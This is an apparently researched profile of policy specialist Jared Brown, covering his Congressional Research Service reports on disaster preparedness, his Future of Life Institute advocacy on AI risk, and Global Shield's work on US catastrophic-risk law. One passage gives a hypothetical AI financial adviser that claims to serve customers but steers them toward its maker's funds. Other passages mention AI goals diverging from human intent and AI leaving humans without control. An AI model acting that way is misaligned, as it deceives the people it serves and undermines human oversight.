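# Jared Brown's career at the Congressional Research Service, the Future of Life Institute and Global Shield

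## Brown's career in outline and his work for Congress on national preparedness

Jared Brown is an American policy specialist who has spent most of his career on how governments prepare for disasters. He analyzed emergency management for the US Congress, then directed policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He later co-founded Global Shield, which lobbies governments on global catastrophic risk.

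Few of the dates in this outline of Brown's career are exact. Brown holds a bachelor's degree in psychology from the University of California, San Diego, and a master's in public policy from Georgetown University, where he specialized in humanitarian crises. He worked on national security and emergency management at the US Department of Transportation before he joined the Congressional Research Service (CRS), according to the Natural Hazards Center's *Jared Brown*, a biography from his CRS years. He was at CRS by October 2011, and CRS still listed him as its contact for disaster loans in a staff directory revised between October 2016 and August 2017.

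Brown left CRS in about 2018 or 2019. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, wrote in *GCRI Welcomes Special Advisor Jared Brown* that Brown had worked at CRS "until recently"; the notice is undated but links to a 2018–2019 summary. Brown had just become an adviser to Baum's institute and to the Future of Life Institute. He later became the Future of Life Institute's director of US and international policy, the title given in *Jared Brown*, a profile by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Global Shield was active by September 2024, when it held a policy summit that Founders Pledge, one of its funders, describes in *Reducing global risks*. Brown testified to a Senate committee in May 2025 as Global Shield's co-founder and executive director.

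Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events severe enough to seriously harm human civilization worldwide. In *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk*, Brown (2025) described these events to the senators as "the very worst crises our nation could face", from nuclear war to severe pandemics. A research group for the Spanish-speaking world adds supervolcanic eruptions and giant asteroids in *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastroficos Globales team*. Most of the disasters Brown studied at CRS were much smaller, such as hurricanes and oil spills, which leave most of the country unharmed and able to send help.

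### The Congressional Research Service

CRS is the nonpartisan staff that researches policy and law exclusively for members and committees of Congress. Its analysts serve both chambers and both parties, often in confidence. The same analyst may have to help a bill's sponsor and its chief opponent, and neither would have much use for an analyst who had publicly sided with the other. So CRS analysts explain a law, measure its effects and set out what Congress could change, but leave the choice to members. A later CRS colleague, Levin (2025), told a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* that his arguments were meant to inform Congress, "not to advocate for a particular policy approach or outcome".

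Brown followed the rule in his work on disaster loans. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lends money to local governments that lose tax revenue after a disaster, and it can cancel the debt if their finances do not recover. In *FEMA's Community Disaster Loan Program*, Brown (2012) calculated that local governments had borrowed about $1,326 million since 1974 and that FEMA had forgiven about $879 million of it. FEMA's decisions on the loans that followed Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005 had caused controversy, and Brown's figures supported more than one view of them. FEMA had fully cancelled a larger share of those loans than of the program's traditional loans (44.2% against 32.7%), but it had forgiven a smaller share of the money lent (67.3% against 97.2%). Brown listed options for Congress, from changing the size of the loans to replacing them with grants or ending the program,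 but did not recommend any of them.

At CRS, Brown also covered proposals to amend the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster relief, and the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on directing private industry for national defense. He returned to the Defense Production Act years later as an advocate.

### Presidential Policy Directive 8

In October 2011 Brown wrote *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*, a Congressional Research Service report on how the country as a whole prepares for disasters. The public archive EveryCRSReport removed the author's name from its copy, but *CRS*, a notice on the research blog beSpacific, identifies Brown as the author.

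The policy he examined rests on all-hazards preparedness, which means planning for natural disasters, terrorism and other man-made disasters within one system. Congress required this by law in 2006, in a reform act that followed failures in the response to Hurricane Katrina. The act required the president to set a national preparedness goal and build a system for reaching it. President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 8 on March 30, 2011, to meet many of those requirements. It replaced a directive George W. Bush issued in 2003, also numbered 8, which already included much of what Congress later required.

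A directive of this kind binds federal agencies. As Brown pointed out, the president cannot use it to command states, cities, companies, charities or private citizens, although the response to any serious disaster depends on them. Obama called preparedness a "shared responsibility" in the opening lines of the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-8*, but he had to secure their cooperation through persuasion and money. Brown thought this could work. States and companies had generally followed earlier directives though no law required it, and the federal government had made some of its guidance a condition of grants. States had to adopt the national system for managing incidents to receive the money.

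Obama's officials divided preparedness into five mission areas and listed the abilities, or core capabilities, that the country needs in each.

| Mission area | What it covers | One of its core capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stopping a threatened or actual act of terrorism | Interdiction and disruption |
| Protection | Securing the country against terrorism and against man-made or natural disasters | Access control and identity verification |
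| Mitigation | Reducing loss of life and property by lessening the impact of disasters | Long-term vulnerability reduction |
| Response | Saving lives and meeting basic needs after a disaster | Mass search and rescue |
| Recovery | Helping communities rebuild housing, infrastructure and the local economy | Housing |

Brown identified four changes from the Bush directive:

- Obama added mitigation to the national goal, which had previously covered only the other four areas.
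- Planners relied less on fixed disaster scenarios.
- They drew up a new list of 32 core capabilities. The Bush-era list had five common capabilities and 29 others.
- Obama ordered a planning framework, a document that assigns roles to federal agencies, for every mission area. Bush had specifically called for only one such document, on response.

Brown wrote that making mitigation a separate mission area might draw attention to work that agencies tend to neglect, or might let everyone outside that area treat mitigation as somebody else's job. He also asked whether states would have to revise the mitigation plans that most of them already had. An emergency-management blogger who recommended the report in Government Technology's *CRS Report on PPD-8* shared this concern and said more bluntly that state and local offices did not have the resources to start again.

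Brown described the new directive as an evolution of the old one. Mayer and McNeill (2011), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had already disagreed in *Two Steps Backward*. They welcomed the emphasis on capabilities but complained that Obama had ignored seven years of work, including the existing capabilities list. They added that $40 billion had gone to states and localities but that the Department of Homeland Security still could not tell which capabilities the country had. Brown's report partly supports them. FEMA had promised to publish a comparison of the old and new lists but had not done so by late October.

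### Capability-based planning

Both presidents used capability-based planning, which means building abilities that are useful across many possible crises instead of planning for a few fixed scenarios. Brown took his main definition from Paul K. Davis of the RAND Corporation, who developed the idea for the military. Davis's planners assume they do not know what is coming. They look for abilities that would help in many situations, and they work within a budget that forces them to choose. The 2006 law defines a capability more precisely, as the means to accomplish a task under specific conditions and to a specific standard, with any suitable mix of trained people, equipment and organization.

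Bush's officials had started from 15 scenarios, some terrorist and some natural, and worked out what responding to each would require. According to Davis, planners then risk fixating on particular enemies and assumptions, and their plan may be of little use for events other than the one they imagined.

Medical surge is the ability to treat far more patients than hospitals normally can. In a hypothetical example, a state expects to need 1,000 extra clinicians for a major earthquake and 800 for a pandemic. If it plans for each separately, with its own reserve, it needs 1,800 people. A capability planner starts with the tasks common to both events, such as calling up licensed staff, sorting patients by urgency, opening temporary wards and tracking free beds. One reserve of 1,000 could do these tasks in either event, or after a chemical explosion for which nobody had written a scenario.

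The shared reserve does not cover everything. Earthquake victims need surgeons and a way out of the damaged area. Pandemic patients need isolation, and neighboring states may have no beds to lend because their own hospitals are full. Tests and vaccines help only in the pandemic, and *National Preparedness*, a later CRS overview by Stienstra, lists both among the persistent difficulties of the COVID-19 response. The saving also shrinks if the earthquake strikes during the pandemic. Planners therefore still have to consider particular events, at least to find out what the shared reserve does not cover.

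Obama's officials still made some use of scenarios. Their draft of the national goal described a "meta-scenario", a catastrophe with no stated cause that strikes without warning in an area where seven million people live. It kills 195,000 of them in the first hours and leaves 265,000 survivors in need of emergency medical care. Such a scenario gives planners a scale to prepare for, including for medical surge, without tying them to one kind of disaster. The final version of the goal mentioned only a "no-notice, cascading incident", and Brown could only suppose that officials had still used the fuller description.

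Officials had also carried out a national risk assessment but kept the complete results classified. Brown judged the published findings too broad to help much in choosing capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's neutrality rules bar it from recommending a policy but allow judgments like this one. Its report explains the method well, but outside readers could not check how officials got from the risks to those 32 capabilities.

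Brown also doubted that "all hazards" included every hazard. He expected the directive to leave out slow disasters such as long droughts and rising seas, which governments deal with through land-use, environmental and economic policy. On his first page, he named the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as an example of the threats facing the country. But regulators and company safety procedures, not emergency planners, usually prevent technological accidents such as oil spills, blackouts, train derailments and dam collapses. He thought the directive would probably guide how the country responds to and recovers from such accidents, but probably wouldn't cover preventing them.

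### The questions for Congress

Brown's first concern was whether the directive matched the statute. Congress had told the president to act through the head of FEMA, but Obama, like Bush, gave the lead to the secretary of homeland security. Brown also found gaps in the recovery framework, which officials had just finished. They had not identified the most efficient and cost-effective federal programs for recovery, although Congress had asked them to.

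Brown then predicted that each framework would organize federal agencies into teams, with one agency coordinating each team and others supporting it. New roles bring new work, and officials may settle overlaps between agencies in ways that Congress dislikes. Because the policy could also impose costs on states, companies and citizens, Brown suggested that Congress check it against a 1995 law on unfunded mandates, which are duties that the federal government imposes without paying for them. Members could also use the list of capabilities to judge how well prepared their own districts were.

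Davis's definition raised the budget question because planning within an economic framework means leaving some things unfunded. Five frameworks could give agencies unfunded responsibilities. If the meta-scenario was the real standard, Congress would have to ask whether existing funding was enough for a disaster of that size. Brown warned that a full evaluation might have to wait until the country averted a major disaster or suffered one.

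Three years later, in *Preparing for Disasters*, Brown (2014) reported that FEMA had published all five frameworks, and he again asked whether the policies met the 2006 law. Congress's auditors had criticized FEMA for lacking the quantifiable measures of preparedness that the law requires. FEMA's annual progress report relied partly on states' ratings of themselves. Those ratings can show where officials think their states are weak (that year, in cybersecurity and housing after disasters), but they do not establish that a state could perform a task to a set standard. Mayer and McNeill had made much the same complaint in 2011.

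The federal government has since turned against the all-hazards approach. In the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), President Donald Trump ordered a review of preparedness policies, including Directive 8, with instructions to "move away from an all-hazards approach". The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), released in June, declared that the approach had "reached the limit of its utility" and called for a "risk-informed" one, with a national register of risks.

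The two approaches are closer than that wording suggests. Obama had also aimed his directive at the threats that pose "the greatest risk" and ordered a national risk assessment. The larger change is that the White House now wants states to pay for routine disasters, with federal help reserved for events that no state can manage alone, which would include most global catastrophes. But the administration also wants officials to measure risk by "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", so how the policy treats the disasters Brown now works on will depend largely on which of them officials consider realistic.

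## AI policy work at the Future of Life Institute

When Brown joined the Future of Life Institute, he gave up the neutrality that CRS had required. The institute's government affairs staff try to persuade officials to adopt particular laws and rules. The Center for a New American Security's profile describes Brown's work as "active advocacy" with US and foreign policymakers, along with formal advice on draft policies. The institute, founded in 2014, also funds research on AI safety. In 2017 it organized the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for developing AI that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers have signed.

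Few public documents from these years name Brown, and no press quotations from him have been found. The fullest record of his views is a podcast interview from February 2020. He was also the contact for a letter to Congress in 2020 and for comments to a federal agency in 2021. He may have written these documents in full or only sent them, so the views in them are attributed here to the institute.

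### Posts and dates

Baum wanted Brown to help the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute reach US policymakers, a growing part of its work. Most of the dates below are approximate.

| Post | Known dates |
|---|---|
| Senior advisor for government affairs, Future of Life Institute | From about 2018 or 2019 until at least 2021 |
| Special advisor for government affairs, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | From about 2018 or 2019 until at least February 2020 |
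| Director of US and international policy, Future of Life Institute | Began in 2021 or later; end date unknown |
| President, Action Fund for Technology and Emerging Risk | In office in 2023, when the fund dissolved |
| Member, Task Force on AI and National Security, Center for a New American Security | Overlapped with the director's post; exact dates unknown |

The table gives the fund's legal name, though the think tank's profile calls it the "Action Fund on Emerging Technology and Risk". It was a 501(c)(4), a kind of US nonprofit that can lobby without the limits that tax law sets for charities. In 2023, Brown worked about five hours a week as its president and received $12,000, according to the fund's tax return for that year, reproduced on the nonprofit-data website Siviq.

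The fund had run a campaign called "Project Global Shield", which urged the US government to assess and reduce global catastrophic risk more thoroughly. The fund spent 2023 closing it. That October, it returned a $626,000 grant to the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had gone bankrupt the year before. The grant equaled about 98% of the fund's 2022 income. The fund gave its last $20,183 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and dissolved in December. The fund's tax return gives no figure for lobbying, and no lobbying filings by the fund have been found, so it is unclear how much direct lobbying it did.

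### Brown's case for acting early

The Future of Life Institute interviewed Brown and Nicolas Moës for *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy* (2020). Moës was an economist at The Future Society, another nonprofit that works on AI governance. The two men discussed why people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities that match or exceed a human's, should care about the AI policies of 2020.

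Brown's main reason was timing. He said US policymakers had paid AI very little attention as late as 2017. By 2020, governments, companies and other groups had issued about 80 sets of AI principles, and some governments were starting to turn principles into binding law. Brown thought governments return to a subject only once every five or ten years, so someone who arrived three years later with a brilliant idea would probably find that the formative law had already passed. He wanted the first laws to be "evergreen", meaning long-lasting and able to adapt as AI became more powerful.

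Brown asked listeners to picture the world in which AGI might arrive, and said a world war would be a bad time for it. He also compared a future in which armies use autonomous weapons indiscriminately with one in which governments have banned them, and argued that the choice would affect governments' capacity to deal with dangerous AGI. He said some early decisions on AI might prove as hard to reverse as the American decision to use nuclear weapons in 1945.

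The prediction about timing held up better in Europe than in the United States. The European Commission proposed a broad AI law in 2021, and the European Union adopted it in 2024. The institute was still asking Congress for a central AI regulator in late 2023. If first laws are hard to change, as Brown argued, so are any mistakes in them, and legislators in 2020 knew little about the systems they would eventually have to govern. "Evergreen" drafting only partly fixes this weakness in his argument.

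Brown also cared about government research budgets, which are set every year and are each a chance to move money toward AI safety. Another pressing decision was who should be legally liable when, say, an autonomous vehicle hits a school bus. Brown warned against "blanket liability" for AI, by which he evidently meant blanket protection from liability. He feared that such protection would encourage people to use AI without questioning it and to hand over decisions they should make themselves. Governments would also have to reconsider who regulates what. US states license drivers, doctors and lawyers, but it was not obvious that they should also oversee an AI that does the same work.

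Brown used flood defenses, an example from his old field, to explain that governments also differ in how much risk they accept. American engineers mostly build these defenses to withstand a storm with a 1% chance of occurring in any year, which leaves about a 26% chance of at least one worse storm over 30 years. Other countries choose different standards, and Brown thought each government would have to make a similar choice about AI. Moës replied that engineers can quantify the force of water fairly easily, while AI's effects depend on how people respond to it. A government can hardly set a similar standard for an AI harm if nobody can estimate how often it will occur.

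The two men agreed that the United States and China did not have to race each other to build more powerful AI. Rivals who expect a large reward for being first have a reason to cut corners on safety, but Brown said that whether racing makes sense to them depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. For example, a country might value winning at 10 points, slower joint development at 5 and a catastrophe at minus 100. If it expects to win and sees a 1% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth about 9 points, so it races. At a 10% chance, racing is worth about minus 1, so joint development is better.

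That calculation leaves out what the rival does. A country that stops while its rival keeps racing gives up the prize and still faces much of the danger. Brown therefore wanted both sides to understand the danger. He cited the Pugwash conferences, at which American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear and biological security during the Cold War. Moës thought the two sides would also need an institution that both accepted and that could enforce an agreement.

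### Submissions to Congress and federal agencies

In January 2020 the White House Office of Management and Budget (2020) asked for comments by March 13 on draft guidance for agencies that regulate AI. Brown said in the interview that people were looking for ways to give the guidance a longer-term focus, but there is no known submission by the institute.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Support for H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), a letter to House members dated March 24, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, quoted the draft's warning that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". The warning describes the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. The budget office kept the warning in its final guidance that November. The institute can't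 have added it by commenting on the draft, which already contained it.

Tegmark's letter, with Brown as contact, offered "full support" for the bill and singled out three provisions:

- Federal money for AI safety research at three agencies, including work on "assurance, verification, validation, security, and control".
- A requirement that researchers seeking AI grants from the National Science Foundation or the Department of Energy submit ethics statements.
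- An order to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

The institute argued that accidents could destroy public trust and hold back whole industries, so managing risk early would help AI developers too. A common framework would also help researchers who did not have to write ethics statements, and would give agencies the risk assessment methods that the budget office's guidance assumed they had.

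Congress put the initiative into the annual defense authorization act, which it passed over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The act created a National AI Initiative Office and gave NIST the job of writing the framework, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. The act included much of what the institute had supported, but the institute's letter praised provisions that the sponsors had already written. The letter shows that the institute supported the bill, but it is little evidence of whether Brown or the institute influenced it.

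In 2021, NIST asked for ideas for its AI Risk Management Framework. The Future of Life Institute sent ten comments in its *Response to the request for Information*, which again named Brown as the contact. The spreadsheet version, *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artifical Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), lists him as the responder.

In its comments, the institute asked NIST to cover catastrophic risks and existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. Some large harms could build up from small effects. Most people would not notice a recommendation system radicalizing 0.1% of its users, but on a platform with 100 million users that is 100,000 people. Other large harms could come from powerful, general AI systems whose goals do not match their developers' intentions. The institute wanted NIST to spend more on safety research and to develop safety requirements for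 applicants for government AI research funding.

The institute also objected to judging an AI system mainly by its expected use, as the European Commission's proposal did. A common way to estimate risk is to multiply the likelihood of each harm by its severity and add up the results. Developers of a general system cannot list everything people will do with it, so their total leaves out the harms from uses they did not foresee. The institute asked NIST for methods that do not require such a list, and asked that organizations treat "generality" as a separate characteristic when they judge whether a system is trustworthy. This reasoning resembles Davis's case for capability-based planning, which Brown had explained to Congress ten years earlier.

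The institute also proposed adding "loyalty". An AI system is loyal to a person to the extent that it serves that person's goals and interests. An AI financial adviser would be disloyal if it claimed to act for its customers but steered them toward its maker's own funds. The institute wanted developers to disclose such conflicts of interest, especially when AI does the work of doctors, lawyers or therapists.

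NIST had said that its first version might leave out aspects of trustworthiness that were not "sufficiently developed". This alarmed the institute because researchers often identify a problem before they can say how likely it is or how to fix it. It called ignoring such risks "especially negligent" where the harm could be irreversible and catastrophic. It suggested safety alerts like those the Food and Drug Administration issues for medicines. But it wanted NIST to communicate "any possible risk" and proposed no threshold, and readers might ignore a long list of speculative warnings.

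In other comments, the institute asked for protection for whistleblowers and for a confidential database of AI incidents, so that companies could report failures without damaging their reputations. Confidentiality might bring in more reports, though outsiders would be less able to check them. NIST's framework was voluntary, and the institute also pointed out that organizations sometimes adopt voluntary rules to dissuade governments from passing binding ones.

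When NIST published a first draft in 2022, the Future of Life Institute commended it for covering low-probability events but again raised the issues of loyalty and general-purpose systems. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez had replaced Brown as the contact. NIST released the finished framework in January 2023. Under it, developers should stop work on a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage them, but its list of trustworthy characteristics includes neither loyalty nor generality. The institute still welcomed the framework as a "global public good" in its *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023).

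### From voluntary rules to licenses

Two months later the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Brown may still have been the institute's policy director, but he did not sign the later statements to the Senate, and no document records his view of the pause.

In July 2023, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, asked in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI* (Aguirre, 2023) for legal and technical means to impose a pause immediately. He also wanted companies to register large groups of computers, submit to audits and get a license before releasing a powerful system. In October, Max Tegmark added in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) that developers should have to prove their systems suitable for release.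 He also asked for more money for safety research and liability for developers, which Brown had called for in 2020. The demand for licenses went well beyond the voluntary framework that the institute had supported that year. By June 2026, when the White House issued an executive order on AI, the institute's president was saying that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

In response to the usual objection that rules like these would slow innovation, Tegmark argued that accidents can slow it more. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he said, the United States authorized no new nuclear plants for over 30 years. He blamed weak oversight for the accident and hostile public opinion for what followed, including measures that made new plants too costly to build. This is a fuller version of the 2020 letter's argument about public trust.

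The example only partly supports his argument. It supports his narrower point that an industry can suffer for decades from one accident. But Three Mile Island already had a federal license, so licensing alone did not prevent the accident, and the costly measures that followed are what opponents of AI regulation fear. Tegmark also argued that existing AI, with further refinement, could deliver nearly all the benefits people had "thus far conceived". That excludes benefits nobody had thought of yet, which are a large part of what the companies building more powerful systems hope to find.

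## Global Shield and the law on global catastrophic risk

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which treats AI as one of several threats to civilization. The Act requires the federal government to assess the worst disasters the world could face and to plan how Americans would survive them. Global Shield, which Brown co-founded, later brought officials and members of Congress together to discuss how to carry out the law.

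### From the Senate bill to the enacted law

The law began as the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), which Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced on June 23. That summer Carson and Rogers, two former members of Congress, urged their successors to pass it. In *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*, they pointed out that the health department prepared for pandemics, NASA tracked asteroids and the State Department worked on arms control, each with its own priorities, resources and sense of urgency. Nobody in government had assessed the threats together. A Republican and a Democrat introduced a companion bill in the House, and the Senate's homeland security committee sent Portman's bill to the full Senate. Congress then put a revised version into the annual defense authorization act, which became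 law on December 23.

The enacted version, now part of the U.S. Code, sets out these steps:

1. The secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA coordinate an assessment with senior officials from across the government. They include officials from the Pentagon, NASA and the departments of State, Energy, and Health and Human Services.
2. The secretary reports the results to four congressional committees. The first report was due within a year, by December 23, 2023, and another is due every ten years.
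3. The secretary adds an annex to each federal interagency operational plan, a document that coordinates agencies' work in a disaster. The annex contains a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, working with states and charities, encouraging people to prepare, and arranging help from allies.
4. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA lead a national exercise to test the strategy, then revise it.
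5. Officials send Congress their recommendations.

The report to Congress must include experts' estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. It must also cover the most worrying threats one by one and list all the others, "including even those that may have very low likelihood". Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, the research group for the Spanish-speaking world, called this the first time a nation had undertaken a detailed analysis of such risks.

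Congress kept much of the June bill's wording but changed who was in charge and dropped some of the work.

| | Senate bill, June 2022 | Enacted law, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The president, supported by a new interagency committee | The secretary of homeland security, with the head of FEMA |
| Who takes part | Includes the intelligence chiefs and the Federal Reserve | Leaves those out; adds the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the foreign aid agency and the Department of Transportation |
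| How often | One assessment | One assessment, then another every ten years |
| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | 30 years | 10 years |
| Intelligence and early warning | A review of how well they work | No review |
| Continuity of operations | A report within 180 days of the assessment | No report |

The change of leadership probably matters most. The president can order the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to contribute, while a secretary of homeland security can only ask. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had supported the interagency committee. It anticipated the complaint that the committee would be unnecessary bureaucracy and answered that the stakes were too high to take chances. That is a good reason to act on these risks, but it doesn't show that a committee would reduce them.

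Congress also widened the definition of a threat. The June bill covered threats that could significantly harm or destroy civilization worldwide or lead to human extinction. The enacted law adds threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", so a long nationwide blackout might count even if it affected no other country.

The planning in the June bill also differs greatly from ordinary disaster relief, because planners were to assume that state and local governments were as badly hit as everyone else or largely unable to function, and that the armed forces were fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help much.

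### Brown's part in its passage

No known public document shows Brown drafting the law, lobbying for it or advising its sponsors. The evidence that he took part is circumstantial. His Action Fund's "Project Global Shield" campaign had sought much of what the law requires. The Center for a New American Security's profile of him mentions his advocacy with policymakers but not the law. Several years earlier, Baum had published a biography that described Brown as supporting the wider catastrophic risk community's outreach to the US government.

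Brown cited the law in his 2025 Senate testimony without claiming credit for it. Carson and Rogers did not mention him or his fund. He may well have worked on the law, since it was close to his job and expertise, but the public record does not establish that he did.

### Founding, funding and work abroad

In his testimony, Brown did not name Global Shield's other founders or say when they started it. The organization has almost the same name as the Action Fund's campaign, but it is unrelated to the climate insurance scheme also called Global Shield.

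Global Shield's first known funding was $550,000 from six members of Founders Pledge, a group of entrepreneurs who give to charity, and a fund the group runs. According to Founders Pledge, the grant filled an urgent funding gap and let an existing team continue its work and launch the organization.

Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, later gave much more. It lists two grants totaling $2,320,000 over two years. An earlier notice from its partner foundation, Good Ventures, lists a single grant of $2,170,000, so the second was presumably $150,000. Longterm Wiki, an online database, dates the funding to February 2025.

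Open Philanthropy said that Global Shield would begin with the United States and Australia, but the funders' notices describe no specific project or result in Australia. More is known about its work on NATO. According to his biography from RUSI, a British defense think tank, Jobe Solomon is Global Shield's director of NATO policy and previously held senior posts at the Pentagon. Article 3 of the NATO treaty obliges the allies to maintain their capacity to resist attack, and Solomon wants to turn their commitments under it into enforceable standards with measurable outcomes. FEMA had struggled for years to measure such outcomes in the United States alone.

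Brown's testimony in May 2025 is the latest evidence found of who leads Global Shield. The organization was still publishing a year later, as Reletter's directory entry *Global Shield's Newsletter* lists a briefing from May 2026. The entry does not confirm who led Global Shield by the end of 2026.

### One organization for every catastrophe

Most groups in this field work on one hazard, such as nuclear weapons or pandemics. Global Shield seeks policies that address all forms of global catastrophic risk. It calls this a "holistic approach" in *Global Shield*, a listing on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist.

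One argument for this comes from capability-based planning. A large nuclear war, a supervolcano and a large asteroid could all fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight and ruin harvests. A government that has stored food and worked out how to ration it is better prepared for any of the three. The risks also affect one another, so a specialist on one may miss a danger that comes from another. The European Leadership Network's policy handbook *How to save the world* (2025) calls for a systemic international approach to nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies because they are interconnected.

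The objection is that specialists achieve more. Persuading two governments to reduce their nuclear arsenals takes different knowledge and contacts from making laboratories safer, and someone who covers everything may not know enough about either. Specialists' results are also easier to see. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* describes a $200,000 grant that let the Pacific Forum, a research institute, resume the only unofficial US–China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues. The grant was less than half of what Founders Pledge raised for Global Shield, and its result is much easier to connect to the money.

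Open Philanthropy, Global Shield's largest known funder, wrote on an older page about global catastrophic risk that it understood the potential impact of funding work on individual risks somewhat better than that of funding work on catastrophic risk as a whole. It did not know whether funding work on individual risks was the better choice. Even its grants to Global Shield came under two specialist headings, AI and biosecurity.

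A general approach to catastrophic risk makes more sense for surviving a catastrophe than for preventing one. Prevention is mostly specialist work, since deflecting an asteroid has little in common with making an AI system safe. After a disaster, people need food, medicine and a working government whatever the cause. Global Shield's documented work is mostly on government planning, continuity and national resilience, where the general approach makes sense. The approach fits AI least well, because it is hard to plan a recovery from a catastrophe whose form nobody can describe.

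### The summit and the RAND assessment

In September 2024 Global Shield held a policy summit on how to implement the 2022 law. Members of Congress attended, along with representatives of FEMA and the RAND Corporation, Davis's research organization. The only account found is from Founders Pledge, which does not report any decisions.

The following month RAND released *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which it had carried out for the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA. The assessment reviewed the unclassified research on six hazards. RAND announced it in a newsletter dated October 31, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024).

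| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions about safety and use | Little data and little rigorous modeling |
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide, large enough for global devastation, hits about every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of nearby objects |
| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C | Strong for the near term, weaker for later decades |
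| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Pandemics | Natural ones will become more frequent | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered germs |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, limited on when, where and with what global effects |

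Willis and colleagues concluded that human activity had been raising overall global catastrophic risk and would probably keep raising it over the next decade. They expected the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall.

The supervolcano figure implies about a 0.2% chance of a supereruption in the next 30 years, the period the law specifies. No such calculation is possible for AI. RAND's researchers found that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous; destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure; and leave humans without control over their future. But they could not say with any confidence how much the risk was changing. Moës had told Brown something similar in 2020.

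They also listed ways to reduce each risk. For AI, these include keeping humans in charge of high-stakes decisions, monitoring systems after release, keeping the ability to withdraw them, and pausing development until safety protocols exist. They presented the pause as an option but did not recommend it. For response and recovery, they listed measures such as evacuation and stored food for the other hazards, but marked AI "not applicable" because the ways a disaster might unfold are so uncertain.

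The assessment does not do everything the law requires. Willis and colleagues left the estimate of combined risk over 30 years out of their list of tasks from the law, and they explained separately why they did not focus on probabilities. Estimates for nuclear war range from almost zero to over 80%, so a single total would mostly reflect which estimate they picked. They recommended that governments fund more research where evidence is poor, write detailed plans where it is good, and adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve.

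### Claims of influence and the continuity review

Founders Pledge has given two accounts of Global Shield's part in this. In one, it notes only that RAND published its assessment after the summit. In the other, the appeal for donations, it says that Global Shield "has already driven Congressional action, leading to RAND's assessment".

The dates do not support the stronger version of the claim. In December 2022, Congress required an assessment, and the two agencies responsible for it asked RAND to do the work. Federal contract numbers include the fiscal year of issue, and the number on RAND's task order points to fiscal 2023, which ended a year before the summit. RAND could hardly have researched, reviewed and published a book-length study in the few weeks after the summit. The claim could be true only if it refers to earlier lobbying for the law itself, which nobody has documented.

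Founders Pledge also credits Global Shield with working with Congress to order a new review of continuity of operations plans, which keep essential government functions running during a disaster. This claim is more plausible. The June 2022 bill called for a report on whether those plans would work after a global catastrophe and what it would cost to fix them, but Congress dropped the report from the final law. An organization that cared about the law would have had good reason to try again. But Founders Pledge is describing its own grant and does not say which law contains the order, and no published review has been found.

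It also calls the existing plans outdated. But FEMA had issued new requirements for agencies' continuity programs in its *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) the month before the summit. A review could still be worthwhile, because new rules for managing those programs do not establish that the plans would survive a nuclear war.

### The law in 2025 and 2026

RAND's assessment came out ten months after the deadline for the government's report to Congress. Founders Pledge says the Department of Homeland Security based its report on RAND's work, but no public copy of that report has been found. There is also no public sign of the catastrophe annexes or the national exercise. Some of this work may exist in restricted form.

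FEMA, which shares responsibility for the law, rescinded its strategic plan in 2025 and then cut staff without first analyzing what workforce it needed, as GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found. The department promised a new plan once FEMA had a confirmed administrator. The Senate confirmed one in August 2026, and GAO still listed the plan as outstanding that month. According to the Congressional Research Service, a council reviewing FEMA has proposed changes to how the agency grants disaster aid, to be phased in over two to three years.

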